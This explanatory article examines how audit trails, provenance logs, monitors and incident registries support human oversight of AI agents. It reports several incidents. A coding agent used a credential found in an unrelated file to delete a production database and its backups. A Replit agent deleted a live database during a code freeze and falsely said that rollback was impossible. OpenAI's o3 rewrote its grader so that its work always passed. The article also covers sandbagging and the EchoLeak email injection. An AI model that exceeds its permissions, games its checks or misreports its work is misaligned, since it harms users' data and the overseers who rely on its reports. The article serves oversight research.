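# Audit Trails, Provenance Logs, Monitoring and Incident Registries as Aids to Human Oversight of AI Work

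## Oversight bandwidth and the four kinds of record

Human oversight of AI means checking what AI systems produce, catching mistakes and stepping in when a system does harm. When most AI systems answered one question at a time, oversight mainly meant reading the answers. AI agents have made oversight harder. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, calling tools such as a web browser, a command line or another company's software, and one instruction can set off hundreds of actions. A firm can double the number of agents it runs within hours, but it cannot find twice as many people able to judge the results that quickly.

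Oversight bandwidth is how much AI-produced work a given group of people can check in a given time. It is effective only to the extent that the checking catches errors. A reviewer who approves 200 code changes a day and misses every faulty one has high bandwidth but no effective bandwidth. The detection rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer or software catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound work they wrongly flag. Both rates can be hard to measure because of feedback latency, the time until the true outcome is known. People notice a missing database at once, but a bad assumption in a financial model may take a year to surface, and until then nobody can tell that the reviewer missed it.

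One way to increase oversight of AI systems is to hire more reviewers. Another is to keep better records of what the systems do, in the hope that the same people will catch more errors and resolve failures sooner. A record can help with one of these and not the other. For example, a log might halve the time an engineer spends on a failed job without helping anyone catch more errors.

### From detection to remedy

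Adjudicating a failure involves five stages. First, someone has to detect the failure. Second, people reconstruct what happened by putting events in order, from the instruction a person gave to the action that did the damage. Third, they find the cause. This includes failure attribution, which means identifying the mistaken step that made the task fail and, where several agents worked together, which agent took it. Fourth, they assign responsibility, which is partly a matter of contract and law. Fifth, they decide on a remedy, both for whoever suffered the harm and for the fault itself. In practice, people don't always follow this order. For example, a company facing angry customers starts on the remedy long before it knows the cause.

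Most failures have several causes, which leaves room for argument about what went wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows a method from aviation and other safety-critical fields and sorts causes into three groups. System factors are fixed features of the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an unclear task, misleading information, or access to more tools than the job needs. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term describes visible behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. Change logs help identify system factors, tool documentation helps identify contextual factors, and the model's reasoning text can help identify all three kinds of cause.

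Their worked example is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending a malicious email. Public advisories described what happened but left out the agent's inputs, reasoning and outputs, so an outsider can reconstruct the attack in outline but not tell why the agent complied.

### What the four records contain

Much of this comes from traces. A trace records, in order, the inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results of one AI run. An organisation may keep whole traces, or keep only extracts from them in one of the four kinds of record below.

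| Record | What it is | Who usually keeps it | Stages it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trail | A kept, time-ordered record of what a system and its users did, from which people can reconstruct events | The company running the agent, and the platforms on which the agent acts | Reconstruction, responsibility |
| Provenance log | A record of which sources, models, tools and people an output came from | The company that builds or deploys the agent | Cause, responsibility |
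| Monitor | Software that watches a running system and raises an alert when something looks wrong; the alerts form the record | The deployer or the model's developer | Detection |
| Incident registry | A shared collection of reported failures and near misses from many systems or organisations | A public body, a non-profit or an industry group | Remedy, and detection of the same fault elsewhere |

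The proposed contents of such records have expanded quickly. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defined activity logs as records of certain inputs and outputs of an agent, useful for forensics after an incident and for improving real-time monitoring. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The list includes every message, all the reasoning text, each read and write to the agent's memory, and the origin of any outside data. It also includes which tools the agent used and which others it could have used, the identity behind each tool call, and who delegated the task. The list is based on expert judgement, and the paper does not compare investigations that had all this information with investigations that did not.

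European law requires less. The EU's AI Act mandates logging throughout the life of a high-risk system and retention of the logs for at least six months, but it doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. The EU has also deferred its high-risk requirements to December 2027 for one class of systems and August 2028 for another. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that six months may be too short if an attacker compromises a system gradually.

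Access is a separate problem, because developers and deployers hold the full logs, and a user or an outside investigator may see none of them. Public registries rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, so their entries lack the activity logs, system details and tool information that Ezell and colleagues consider necessary for finding causes. Even someone with full access has more text than they can read, which has led to interest in AI readers, models that read traces after the event and report what happened. Whoever keeps a record may also have reasons to alter it, so some designs are tamper-evident, meaning that people can detect later changes.

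### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that held customers' data. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete data at Railway, its cloud host. The agent used the token to delete a storage volume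 with one command. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored in that volume.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. The data came back on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, quotes both men as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper was involved. When Cooper first learned of the problem is less clear, because Crane's original post already contains a reply from him.

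One relevant audit trail is the agent's own trace, if PocketOS or Cursor kept it. It would contain the credential error, the search through the files, the reasoning text that came before the deletion command, and the command itself. Crane reproduces the command, but for the agent's reasons he relies on an explanation he asked it to write afterwards. That explanation lists the safety rules the agent had broken and attributes the deletion to a guess that it would affect only staging. Crane presents it as a confession, but it may not match what led to the deletion. Futurism likewise warned that an account based on the AI's self-diagnosis is not wholly reliable. The earlier reasoning text would be better evidence, though it too can differ from the process that produced an action.

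Railway keeps the other trail. According to its documentation page *Audit Logs*, each entry records the event, time, project, environment and actor. The actor can be a user, Railway's staff or Railway's automated system, but there is no category for agents. The entry for this deletion would therefore presumably have shown a PocketOS user removing a production volume. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab likewise writes that the company's interface honoured the request as it would one from a command line or an automated script. Modal, another cloud host, labels people and service accounts separately, according to its own *Audit Logs*, but that helps only if the agent has its own account and does not use somebody else's token. Railway keeps entries for 18 months on its most expensive plan and for 48 hours on its cheapest, on which the entry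 for this deletion would have expired by Sunday afternoon.

A provenance log would have been more useful for explaining how a staging task reached production. It would link the token to the file where the agent found it, the person who created it and its intended purpose, and it would record where the volume's identifier came from. An investigator with that log would soon ask about the token's permissions as well as the model's behaviour.

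ICAEW, the accountancy institute, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data but could do nothing. An alert about the deletion itself would have come too late. An alert a little earlier, when the agent took a credential from an unrelated file, might have helped if software had been able to pause the run. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, and Railway has now added the same delay to the old endpoint that the agent called. With that delay, even a slow human response to an alert can save the data.

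The registries contained warnings before the event. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* describes how an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on code changes. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) covers a similar loss in March 2026. A reader of either entry would have known that coding agents sometimes destroy production data, but not that a particular token at Railway allowed it. The entries made afterwards are thin. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* relies on three news articles and is correct in outline, including the over-broad token, but its automatic list of similar incidents includes an unbalanced video game, a security robot in a fountain and a 2016 cryptocurrency hack, and omits the Replit deletion. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and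 Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, classifies a car rental software company under real estate and reports significant data loss without mentioning the recovery.

Crane could not have learned from any of the four kinds of record whether the data still existed, which was what he most needed to know that weekend. The data did still exist. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the old endpoint had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. In the Replit case, the agent wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, which also delayed recovery. Crane and Abdelwahab both say the wait ended when someone with the authority to act took up the case.

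Better records would not have settled who was to blame either. Crane and Railway published the same command and agree on nearly every step. Crane faults Cursor for advertising guardrails that failed and Railway for an interface that asked for no confirmation. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had a token with full permissions. Crane and Railway disagree on one fact, which is whether Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions. Crane says every token has full permissions, while Abdelwahab lists four levels of access and concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

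### Errors caught per reviewer-hour

For the detection stage, a simple measure shows where a record might help:

errors caught per reviewer-hour = items checked per hour × share of those items that are wrong × detection rate

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer checks 6 items an hour, 2% of the items are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones. The reviewer then catches 0.072 errors an hour, or roughly one every 14 hours.

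| Change | Items per hour | Share wrong | Detection rate | Errors caught per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2% | 60% | 0.072 |
| Double the speed | 12 | 2% | 60% | 0.144 |
| Aim review at a suspect set | 6 | 20% | 60% | 0.72 |
| Raise detection | 6 | 2% | 75% | 0.09 |

Directing reviewers to the work most likely to contain errors helps far more than any other change here, because errors are rare and reviewers spend most of their day on sound work. Better detection helps less, since even a perfect reviewer at the original speed would reach only 0.12. Doubling the speed helps fully only if the reviewer stays as careful as before. If detection falls to 30% at the faster pace, the result is 0.072 again.

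Aimed review misses every error outside the chosen set, which is a serious drawback. Suppose 1,000 items contain 20 errors, and a monitor picks out 50 items containing 10 of them. The reviewer checks those 50 in a little over eight hours and catches 6 errors, but the other 10 errors are in the 950 items that nobody reviews. Checking all 1,000 items would catch 12 errors and take about 167 hours. The formula also counts a misspelt label and a deleted database as one error each, and it leaves out the hours people spend on the later stages of adjudication. It does account for false alarms, because each sound item a monitor flags takes up reviewing time and lowers the share of reviewed items that are wrong.

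### Three views and five questions

There are three main views of what records can do for oversight. The first is that better records let human reviewers work faster and look in the right places. An economic model of the cost of verification makes this view more formal. The second is that people will never read this many records, so AI must read them first and pass on what deserves a human's time. The third, held by sceptics, is that making AI work visible achieves little unless somebody has the attention to look, the authority to stop the work and a duty to act.

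The evidence bears on five disputed questions: whether people can trust a record, whether traces help them find errors, whether records shorten failure investigations, whether monitoring catches errors in deployed systems, and whether incident registries help anyone find or prevent them.

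## The case that better records multiply human reviewers

The hope is that better records will let each reviewer check more work, because AI has made work easy to produce while checking it still takes an expert's time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic model around this difference. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can work with broad autonomy across many kinds of task.

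Records are a large part of their remedy. They argue that audited traces, incident registries, archives of outcomes and provenance logs make failures "quickly adjudicable", and that continuous monitoring lets an expert oversee more work per hour. If they are right, a firm could run more agents safely without finding more experts.

### What it costs to check a task

In the model, the cost of having a person verify a task is:

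c_H = w × t_fb / S

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c_H | The cost of having a human verify the task |
| w | The expert's wage, here per hour |
| t_fb | Feedback latency, the time until the truth about the outcome becomes known |
| S | The expert's stock of relevant experience |
| B | The verification budget, the most that anyone will pay to check the task |
| m_H | The share of all tasks for which c_H is below B, so that people can afford to verify them |
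| m_A | The share of all tasks that agents can do for less than a human wage |
| Δm | The "measurability gap", m_A − m_H |

Feedback takes anywhere from milliseconds, for a compiler error, to years, for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost of review because an expert can often foresee how work will turn out without waiting for the result. The budget for review depends on what the task is worth and what the firm would have to pay if the work failed.

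A task that agents can do cheaply falls in the paper's "safe industrial zone" if people can afford to verify the work, and in its "runaway risk zone" if nobody can. Firms still have a reason to use agents in the runaway risk zone, because they keep the savings while customers and other outsiders bear part of the damage.

Proposition 4 of the paper sets out how governance can move tasks into the safe zone, and its third part covers records. Tools and logs that let people see what a system is doing (observability) lower t_fb. Tools that let an expert accomplish more in an hour (augmentation) raise the effective value of S. Either change lowers c_H for the tasks it affects. For some tasks, c_H falls from above the budget to below it, so m_H rises. If agents' abilities stay the same, the gap narrows.

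Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour, the latency is 10 hours and S is 2. The check then costs $500, so nobody will pay for it if the budget is $300.

| Change | w | t_fb | S | c_H | Within the $300 budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | 10 hours | 2 | $500 | No |
| Cut latency by 30% | $100 | 7 hours | 2 | $350 | No |
| Halve latency | $100 | 5 hours | 2 | $250 | Yes |
| Double effective experience with better tools | $100 | 10 hours | 4 | $250 | Yes |
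| Hire an expert with twice the experience at $250 an hour | $250 | 10 hours | 4 | $625 | No |

The 30% cut makes the check cheaper but still not affordable, which is why the proposition guarantees only that m_H will not fall. The last row illustrates what the paper calls verification cost disease. If wages rise faster than experience, a better expert costs more to check the same task. Records look attractive by comparison because they can shorten latency without raising wages. Read literally, the formula also supports the claim that better records multiply reviewers, since $3,000 pays for six checks at $500 each or twelve at $250.

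In the model, easier checking also improves the agents' alignment, a number between 0 and 1 for how closely they follow human intent. Over time, alignment settles at T / (T + η × Δm), where T is the share of human time spent on steering and checking, η (eta) is how fast agents drift when nobody corrects them, and Δm is the gap. The formula applies when the gap is positive. With T at 0.3 and η at 1, narrowing the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 raises alignment from about 0.43 to 0.6, without people spending more time on steering and checking.

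The gap is a rough gauge, however. Suppose agents can do 60% of tasks and people can afford to verify 60%, but only 30% are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet for 30% of tasks, agents can do the work and nobody can afford to check it. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use the gap for cases in which automation spreads faster than affordable checking. A better log therefore reduces unchecked work only if it covers tasks that agents do.

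### Precedents and provenance

Past cases can make the next one cheaper to settle. In a discussion of online platforms, the paper adds a precedent term, χ (chi), to the formula:

c_H = w × t_fb / (S × χ)

The value of χ rises as an organisation builds up a library of incidents, disputes and rulings. If the library doubles χ from 1 to 2, the $500 check costs $250. In the paper's example, a payments company with years of disputed charges on file can classify an odd new case faster than a newcomer can. Similarly, a cloud host that has already decided who pays when an agent misuses a token with overly broad permissions might settle the next such case in an afternoon.

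The most useful entries for this purpose show what experts rejected and why. They include edits to a draft contract, a senior engineer's reasons for blocking a release, and near misses. In an interview for Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini says this material teaches people and machines "what to reject". He compares good observability to a cockpit, which summarises complicated behaviour, alerts the pilot to anomalies and keeps a record for later.

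The precedent term depends on the quality of the library. Catalini and colleagues warn that with enough fake activity, a larger library can make new cases harder to judge. Somebody also has to find the right precedent, which the AI Incident Database's automatic matching failed to do for the PocketOS deletion. Finally, Catalini and colleagues assume that χ grows with the library but don't say how quickly, so they give no reason to expect the thousandth case to save as much as the tenth.

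Cryptographic provenance lowers a different part of the cost of checking. A buyer who receives a report from an AI system may want to know which model version wrote it, what data and tools the system used, and who approved it. Suppose establishing this accounts for $300 of a $500 check. If digital signatures and tamper-evident logs let the buyer confirm it for $50, the whole check costs $250 and fits the budget. The authors expect buyers to pay more for work that comes with such evidence, because they can rely on it at lower cost.

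A valid signature shows where a record came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the work is correct. For example, signing the PocketOS deletion command would not have made it any less destructive.

The paper also recommends blockchains for sharing safety information between organisations. Catalini has a professional background in this technology, having co-created the digital currency project Diem and co-founded the company Lightspark, according to Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*. The cost argument requires only that the buyer can establish the origin of the work cheaply and has reason to believe the answer, with or without a blockchain.

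### The policy programme

A company that investigates a failure and publishes what it learned bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit. Catalini and colleagues conclude that the market will therefore produce too few such records and that firms will repeat one another's mistakes. They want governments to fund registries of incidents and outcomes as public goods, and to require common audit formats and incident categories in critical sectors so that one firm can use another's findings. They also propose safe harbours, which would legally protect companies whose systems demonstrably make oversight easier, for instance through strong provenance, independent audits and reliable ways to undo an action.

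Liability supports the rest of the programme because it determines the budget B. A firm that pays nothing when its agents cause harm has little reason to spend money on checking them. If its budget for the task in the example were $50, a log that cut the cost of checking from $500 to $250 would change nothing. The paper therefore suggests mandatory insurance or capital reserves for companies that deploy highly autonomous agents. Insurers need standard incident reports and auditable traces before they can set a premium. The paper's example is ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that launched an insured agent in February 2026 after the agent underwent simulated attacks to establish its risks.

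The paper's advice to governments conflicts with its advice to companies. It tells firms to treat failure logs and near misses as a competitive advantage and to keep their checking systems private. A company that followed this advice would have a good reason to send as little as possible to a public registry. The paper acknowledges that private incentives discourage sharing, which is why it wants the state to require shared formats and pay for shared data. It doesn't explain how to get firms to hand over records that it counts among their most valuable assets.

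The argument spread quickly. Clark (2026) summarised it in his AI newsletter, *Import AI 447*, on 2 March, within weeks of publication. In June, MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) promoted the working paper and its call to treat verification infrastructure as a public good. In July, Wu presented the argument at a California town hall on AI and work organised by the office of State Senator Josh Becker. Wu's slides, *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (2026), recommend liability for unchecked output and public funding for shared benchmarks, audit trails and incident registries, but do not estimate how much checking the funding would buy.

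Catalini's priorities differ somewhat. When Farsight asked where policymakers should start, he put retraining first, open-source models second, and public data on outcomes and failures third. He also argued that making verification easier to build and fund would do more than "any safety mandate written in advance". That is hard to reconcile with the paper's proposals for mandatory insurance and enforced audit formats.

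### Waiting time and reading time

Proposition 4 follows from the definitions. The formula makes cost rise with latency, so reducing latency lowers cost and lets more tasks fit a fixed budget. Whether real audit trails and registries lower latency, and by how much, is an empirical question, and the paper offers no data on it. The statistics it cites concern other matters, such as the rapid rise in AI scores on a coding benchmark and the fall in employment among young workers. None of them compares reviewers who had good records with those who did not. The paper also leaves the full mathematical treatment of several extensions, including the one on provenance, to a later version.

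A more specific problem is that the formula multiplies an hourly wage by the time until the truth comes out, and an expert isn't working for most of that time. Catalini and colleagues do this deliberately, because they count verification as the whole period in which somebody remains responsible for an undiscovered error. On this view, an investment that takes an afternoon to review can take years to verify. That may be a sensible way to price risk, but it is little help in estimating oversight bandwidth. The increase from six checks to twelve follows only if the ten hours in the example were hours of work.

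Suppose instead that they consist of one hour of reading and nine of waiting. A log that shows the outcome early might add an hour of reading and cut the wait to three hours, for a total of five hours and a cost of $250. The task is now affordable in the model, but the reviewer reads for two hours instead of one and so completes half as many reviews. If the log doesn't show the outcome, the extra hour of reading is added to the full nine-hour wait, and the cost rises to $550. Some records do reduce reading time, for example by pointing the reviewer to the few lines that changed. The claim that records multiply reviewers depends on this reduction in reading time, which the formula does not separate from a shorter wait.

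A log can shorten the wait only if it contains the fact people are waiting to learn. A failed test or a deletion command appears in a log as soon as it happens. But even a complete record of how the agent wrote a financial model won't show whether the model's growth assumption was sound. Similarly, the records in the PocketOS case could show the deletion but not whether the data had survived.

### Checks that miss errors

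The model counts a task as verifiable if checking it fits within somebody's budget, regardless of what share of errors the check catches. A reviewer who approved everything at a glance would therefore make many tasks count as verifiable.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A verifier must be cheap, but it must also be sound, so that what it accepts tends to be true, and robust, so that a system trained to get its claims accepted cannot regularly do so with false ones. The affordability test in Catalini and colleagues covers only the first requirement. In a simulation in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a verifier picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 candidate answers, using scores that had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. It achieved 50.2% of the improvement possible with a perfect verifier. This result matches a formula in which the gain is proportional to the correlation,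 so it illustrates how much soundness can matter but does not measure the performance of human reviewers.

Rare errors make it harder to know whether an AI system deserves trust. *The Verification Tax* (2026) studies calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If an auditor has m examples with known correct answers and the model's error rate is ε, the smallest estimation error the auditor can guarantee is proportional to (L × ε / m)^(1/3), where L limits how sharply the mismatch between confidence and accuracy can vary with confidence. If the auditor wants precision equal to a fixed fraction of the error rate, halving the error rate quadruples the number of examples needed. When the auditor can choose which inputs to test, the estimation error scales as √(ε / m) instead, and halving the error rate only doubles the number needed.

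This theorem means that without known answers, no method can guarantee a calibration error below one half on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. That includes asking another model to judge the work and checking the model's reasoning text. A registry of cases with confirmed outcomes supplies known answers, so it could help an auditor where a larger collection of unreviewed traces could not. But the theorem concerns worst cases and average calibration, so a trace can still show a reviewer that an agent skipped a test on a particular job.

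### Review logs as training data

Developers can also use records of expert review to train AI systems. When a lawyer marks up a contract or an engineer rejects a code change, the log captures an example of expert judgement. Experts who check AI work therefore produce data later used to automate their own jobs, which Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. Refusing to take part would rarely prevent this, because few experts have knowledge that nobody else has, and a competitor can accept the fee instead.

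This undermines the prediction that observability narrows the gap between what agents do and what people can check. The proof holds the power of automation fixed, while the codifier's curse implies that review logs increase it. Suppose better logs raise the share of tasks that people can check from 30% to 35%, and training on those logs raises the share that agents can do from 60% to 70%. People can check more than before, but the gap has widened from 30 percentage points to 35. The core model omits this feedback to keep the mathematics manageable, so it can't show which effect is larger. A firm could keep its review logs out of training, but it would give up some of their commercial value.

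Automation may also reduce the supply of experts. In the model, experience (S) settles at the time spent on routine work plus the time spent on simulated practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If agents take over the routine work and nobody adds simulated practice, S falls. If it drops from 2 to 1.5, checking the task that became affordable when its latency fell to five hours costs $333, which is over budget again, even though the log is as good as before. Records can help here too, and the paper suggests using old failure logs to train junior staff.

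The evidence for this decline is indirect. The paper cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That is consistent with firms training fewer future reviewers, but it doesn't measure anyone's ability to check AI work. The effect on senior expertise would also take years to appear.

Catalini and colleagues write that relying on visibility alone is "fragile", because the complexity of what agents do grows faster than people's capacity to verify it. They don't expect AI checkers to close the gap safely either, since a checker may share the blind spots of the agent it checks. They also want agents that stay close to human intent when nobody is looking, and systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when checking is weak. Railway's delay on deletions is a modest precaution of this kind.

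## The case that AI should read the records first

Catalini and colleagues expect good records to help experts get more done per hour, but someone still has to read the records. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) that the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. (A token is a fragment of text, averaging about three quarters of an English word.) Some traces run to millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million-token trace.

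People who want AI to read the records first conclude that humans can read only what a machine has selected for them. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, think some models will inevitably have to oversee others. They cite METR, an independent evaluator that had AI do most of the reading when it investigated a swarm of OpenAI agents.

An AI reader chooses which records people review, so people will probably never look at the ones it passes over. The case for AI readers therefore depends on their detection and false alarm rates.

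### How the process works

Someone first gathers the agent's trace and any logs from the services it used, and puts the events in order. In the PocketOS case, that would mean combining Cursor's trace with Railway's audit log. Someone then sets a question whose answer a person can check, such as "Did the agent use a credential that the task didn't give it?" This is easier to answer than "What went wrong?", which requires the reader to decide what matters.

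The AI reader then scans the trace and returns findings with quotations and step numbers. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. The system first works out how the agents should have approached the task, without looking at the intermediate steps, so that it doesn't adopt the failed agents' assumptions. It then cuts the trace into short windows and summarises each, keeping the original text alongside. Next, it marks which steps depend on which, because a reasonable step that builds on a false result inherits the error rather than causing it. Finally, it picks out up to three suspect steps and checks whether correcting each one would have led to the right result.

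Quotations let a person check a finding without reading the whole trace. A text search can show whether the quoted line exists at the stated step, which exposes invented evidence but not cases where the AI misunderstood a real line.

Software then ranks the findings and groups similar ones, so that forty runs with the same fault can reach a person as one case. People check the top of the list and a random sample of the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends letting the reviewer accept the machine's proposal, revise it or decline to decide. The stored record should keep the proposal separate from the attribution that the person signs, so that a later investigator can tell them apart.

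### Naming the agent and the step

Much of the research on AI readers concerns failure attribution, which usually means finding the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have produced the right outcome. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the field's two standard scores. Agent accuracy is the share of failures for which the reader names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it names the exact step. If a coding agent makes the decisive error at step 5 and the reader blames the same agent's message at step 9, the reader gets credit for the agent but not for the step.

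The 2025 benchmark Who&When established this task. It contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, and people labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. An algorithm assembled the team of agents in 126 of the runs, which average nine steps. The other 58 come from hand-crafted systems and average 29 steps.

*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is far larger, with 12,326 failures. It creates them by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen step and then injecting an error, so the step that caused the failure is known without people having to find it.

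The Who&When benchmark records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from such logs. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, was published in April and contains complete traces of 220 failures that nobody deliberately introduced, with the means to re-run them. Given the complete trace and the correct answer to the task, an AI reader that could search the files identified the agent responsible in 65.9% of cases and the step responsible in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the scores fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the reader re-run parts of the task raised step accuracy to 33.3%, a smaller gain than the fuller record gave.

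On Who&When, FALAT identified the right step in 46.0% of the algorithm-generated failures and 29.1% of the hand-crafted ones. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) reports 94.9% on 550 synthetic failures for a program that follows dependencies backwards from the visible error and needs no language model.

Newer models do better than FALAT did, even when they are simply asked to find the mistaken step. Zheng and colleagues tried this with several commercial models on Who&When traces. GPT-5.6 Terra found the step in 52.4% of the algorithm-generated failures, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the hand-crafted ones, the best result on each set. Opus 5 was best at naming the responsible agent, with 82.1% correct on the hand-crafted failures. Judging from the percentages, the test sets had only about 63 algorithm-generated and 28 hand-crafted traces, so small differences between models mean little.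 The list of models also omits GPT-6 Astra.

Another system's accuracy varied widely with the test material. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to rank steps by their words and word fragments. It found the right step in 90.9% of the injected failures in Who&When Pro but in only 27.1% of the natural failures in TraceElephant.

| Reader | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
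|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT (Rafi and colleagues) | Who&When, algorithm-generated | – | 46.0% |
| FALAT (Rafi and colleagues) | Who&When, hand-crafted | – | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, algorithm-generated | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | Who&When, hand-crafted | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Searching reader (Chen, Wang and colleagues) | TraceElephant, natural | 65.9% | 30.3% |
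| RecordRoute (Duan and colleagues) | TraceElephant, natural | – | 27.1% |
| RecordRoute (Duan and colleagues) | Who&When Pro, injected | – | 90.9% |
| AgentTrace (Wang) | Synthetic, one cause each | – | 94.9% |

### Why the scores differ

The highest scores come from errors that researchers planted, and planted errors can be detectable from their wording alone. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested a word-counting classifier that processes each step separately. It can't detect mistakes by comparing steps for contradictions, the way a careful reader would find many of them. It still found the faulty step in all 311 traces from one agent system in Who&When Pro, and in 95.2% of 3,276 traces from another. GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% on the first system. The planted steps may state their mistakes openly or carry signs of the instruction that produced them, but Xu and Gao's tests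 don't distinguish between these explanations.

Readers trained on such material can score well on it and fail elsewhere. In the 311 traces, the agent's recorded reasoning almost always stopped at the error. Small models trained on these traces scored close to 100%, but when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves the single-agent traces in Who&When Pro out of its tests because scores on them are close to the maximum. Given the classifier's results, those high scores may reflect how the errors were planted as much as the readers' skill.

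The classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3% overall on another benchmark, AFTraj, which mixes planted and natural failures. The classifier scored higher on planted failures (65.7% to 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 scored higher on natural ones (54.5% to 20.0%). The natural failures are more relevant to a company choosing an AI to read records of its own incidents, although some of this difference may come from the kinds of task involved.

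AgentTrace also had the advantage of simple traces, with only 8 to 15 steps and one cause each. Wang placed 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3, and a version of AgentTrace that used only a step's position in the trace scored 87.3%. Wang argues that early mistakes also do the most damage in real systems, which is plausible, but concedes that real failures often have several causes. Of the 28 cases that AgentTrace got wrong, 12 had more than one plausible cause.

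People disagree about the right answer, which also partly explains the low scores on natural failures. TraceElephant's annotators, working independently, had agreement scores of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Rules for assigning blame differ too. Suppose a research agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through. TraceElephant blames the checker, because the run was still recoverable until then. FALAT's definition puts the error at the invention, because correcting it would also have saved the run. Accuracy against one official label therefore understates how often a reader's answer is useful, though this seems unlikely to account for most of the misses.

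Some of the missing ability may already exist inside the models. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the algorithm-generated failures, compared with 14.3% for the model's own best answers. The comparison favors the classifier because it was trained on labelled failures and the model was not. Still, better methods of extracting an answer could raise scores without a larger model.

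### Finding misconduct

It is easier to tell whether an agent misbehaved than to find which step ruined a task. In October 2026, Hall and Thompson tested whether models could detect misconduct in logs from METR's tests of frontier models. Human reviewers had labelled the logs for two kinds of misconduct, reward hacking (cheating to score well on a task) and sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do). Hall and Thompson gave the logs to GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a prompt close to METR's original.

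At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every model caught, OpenAI's o3 had changed the function that graded its work so that it always passed, and explained the trick in its reasoning. Other cases were less obvious, and catching more of them meant accepting more false alarms. The sandbagging examples are somewhat artificial, because researchers typically told a model to sabotage the task and then removed the instruction from its reasoning.

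The consequences of a 5% false alarm rate depend heavily on how common misconduct is. The table assumes 100,000 traces and a detection rate of 80%.

| Share with misconduct | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% | 2,000 |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% | 20 |

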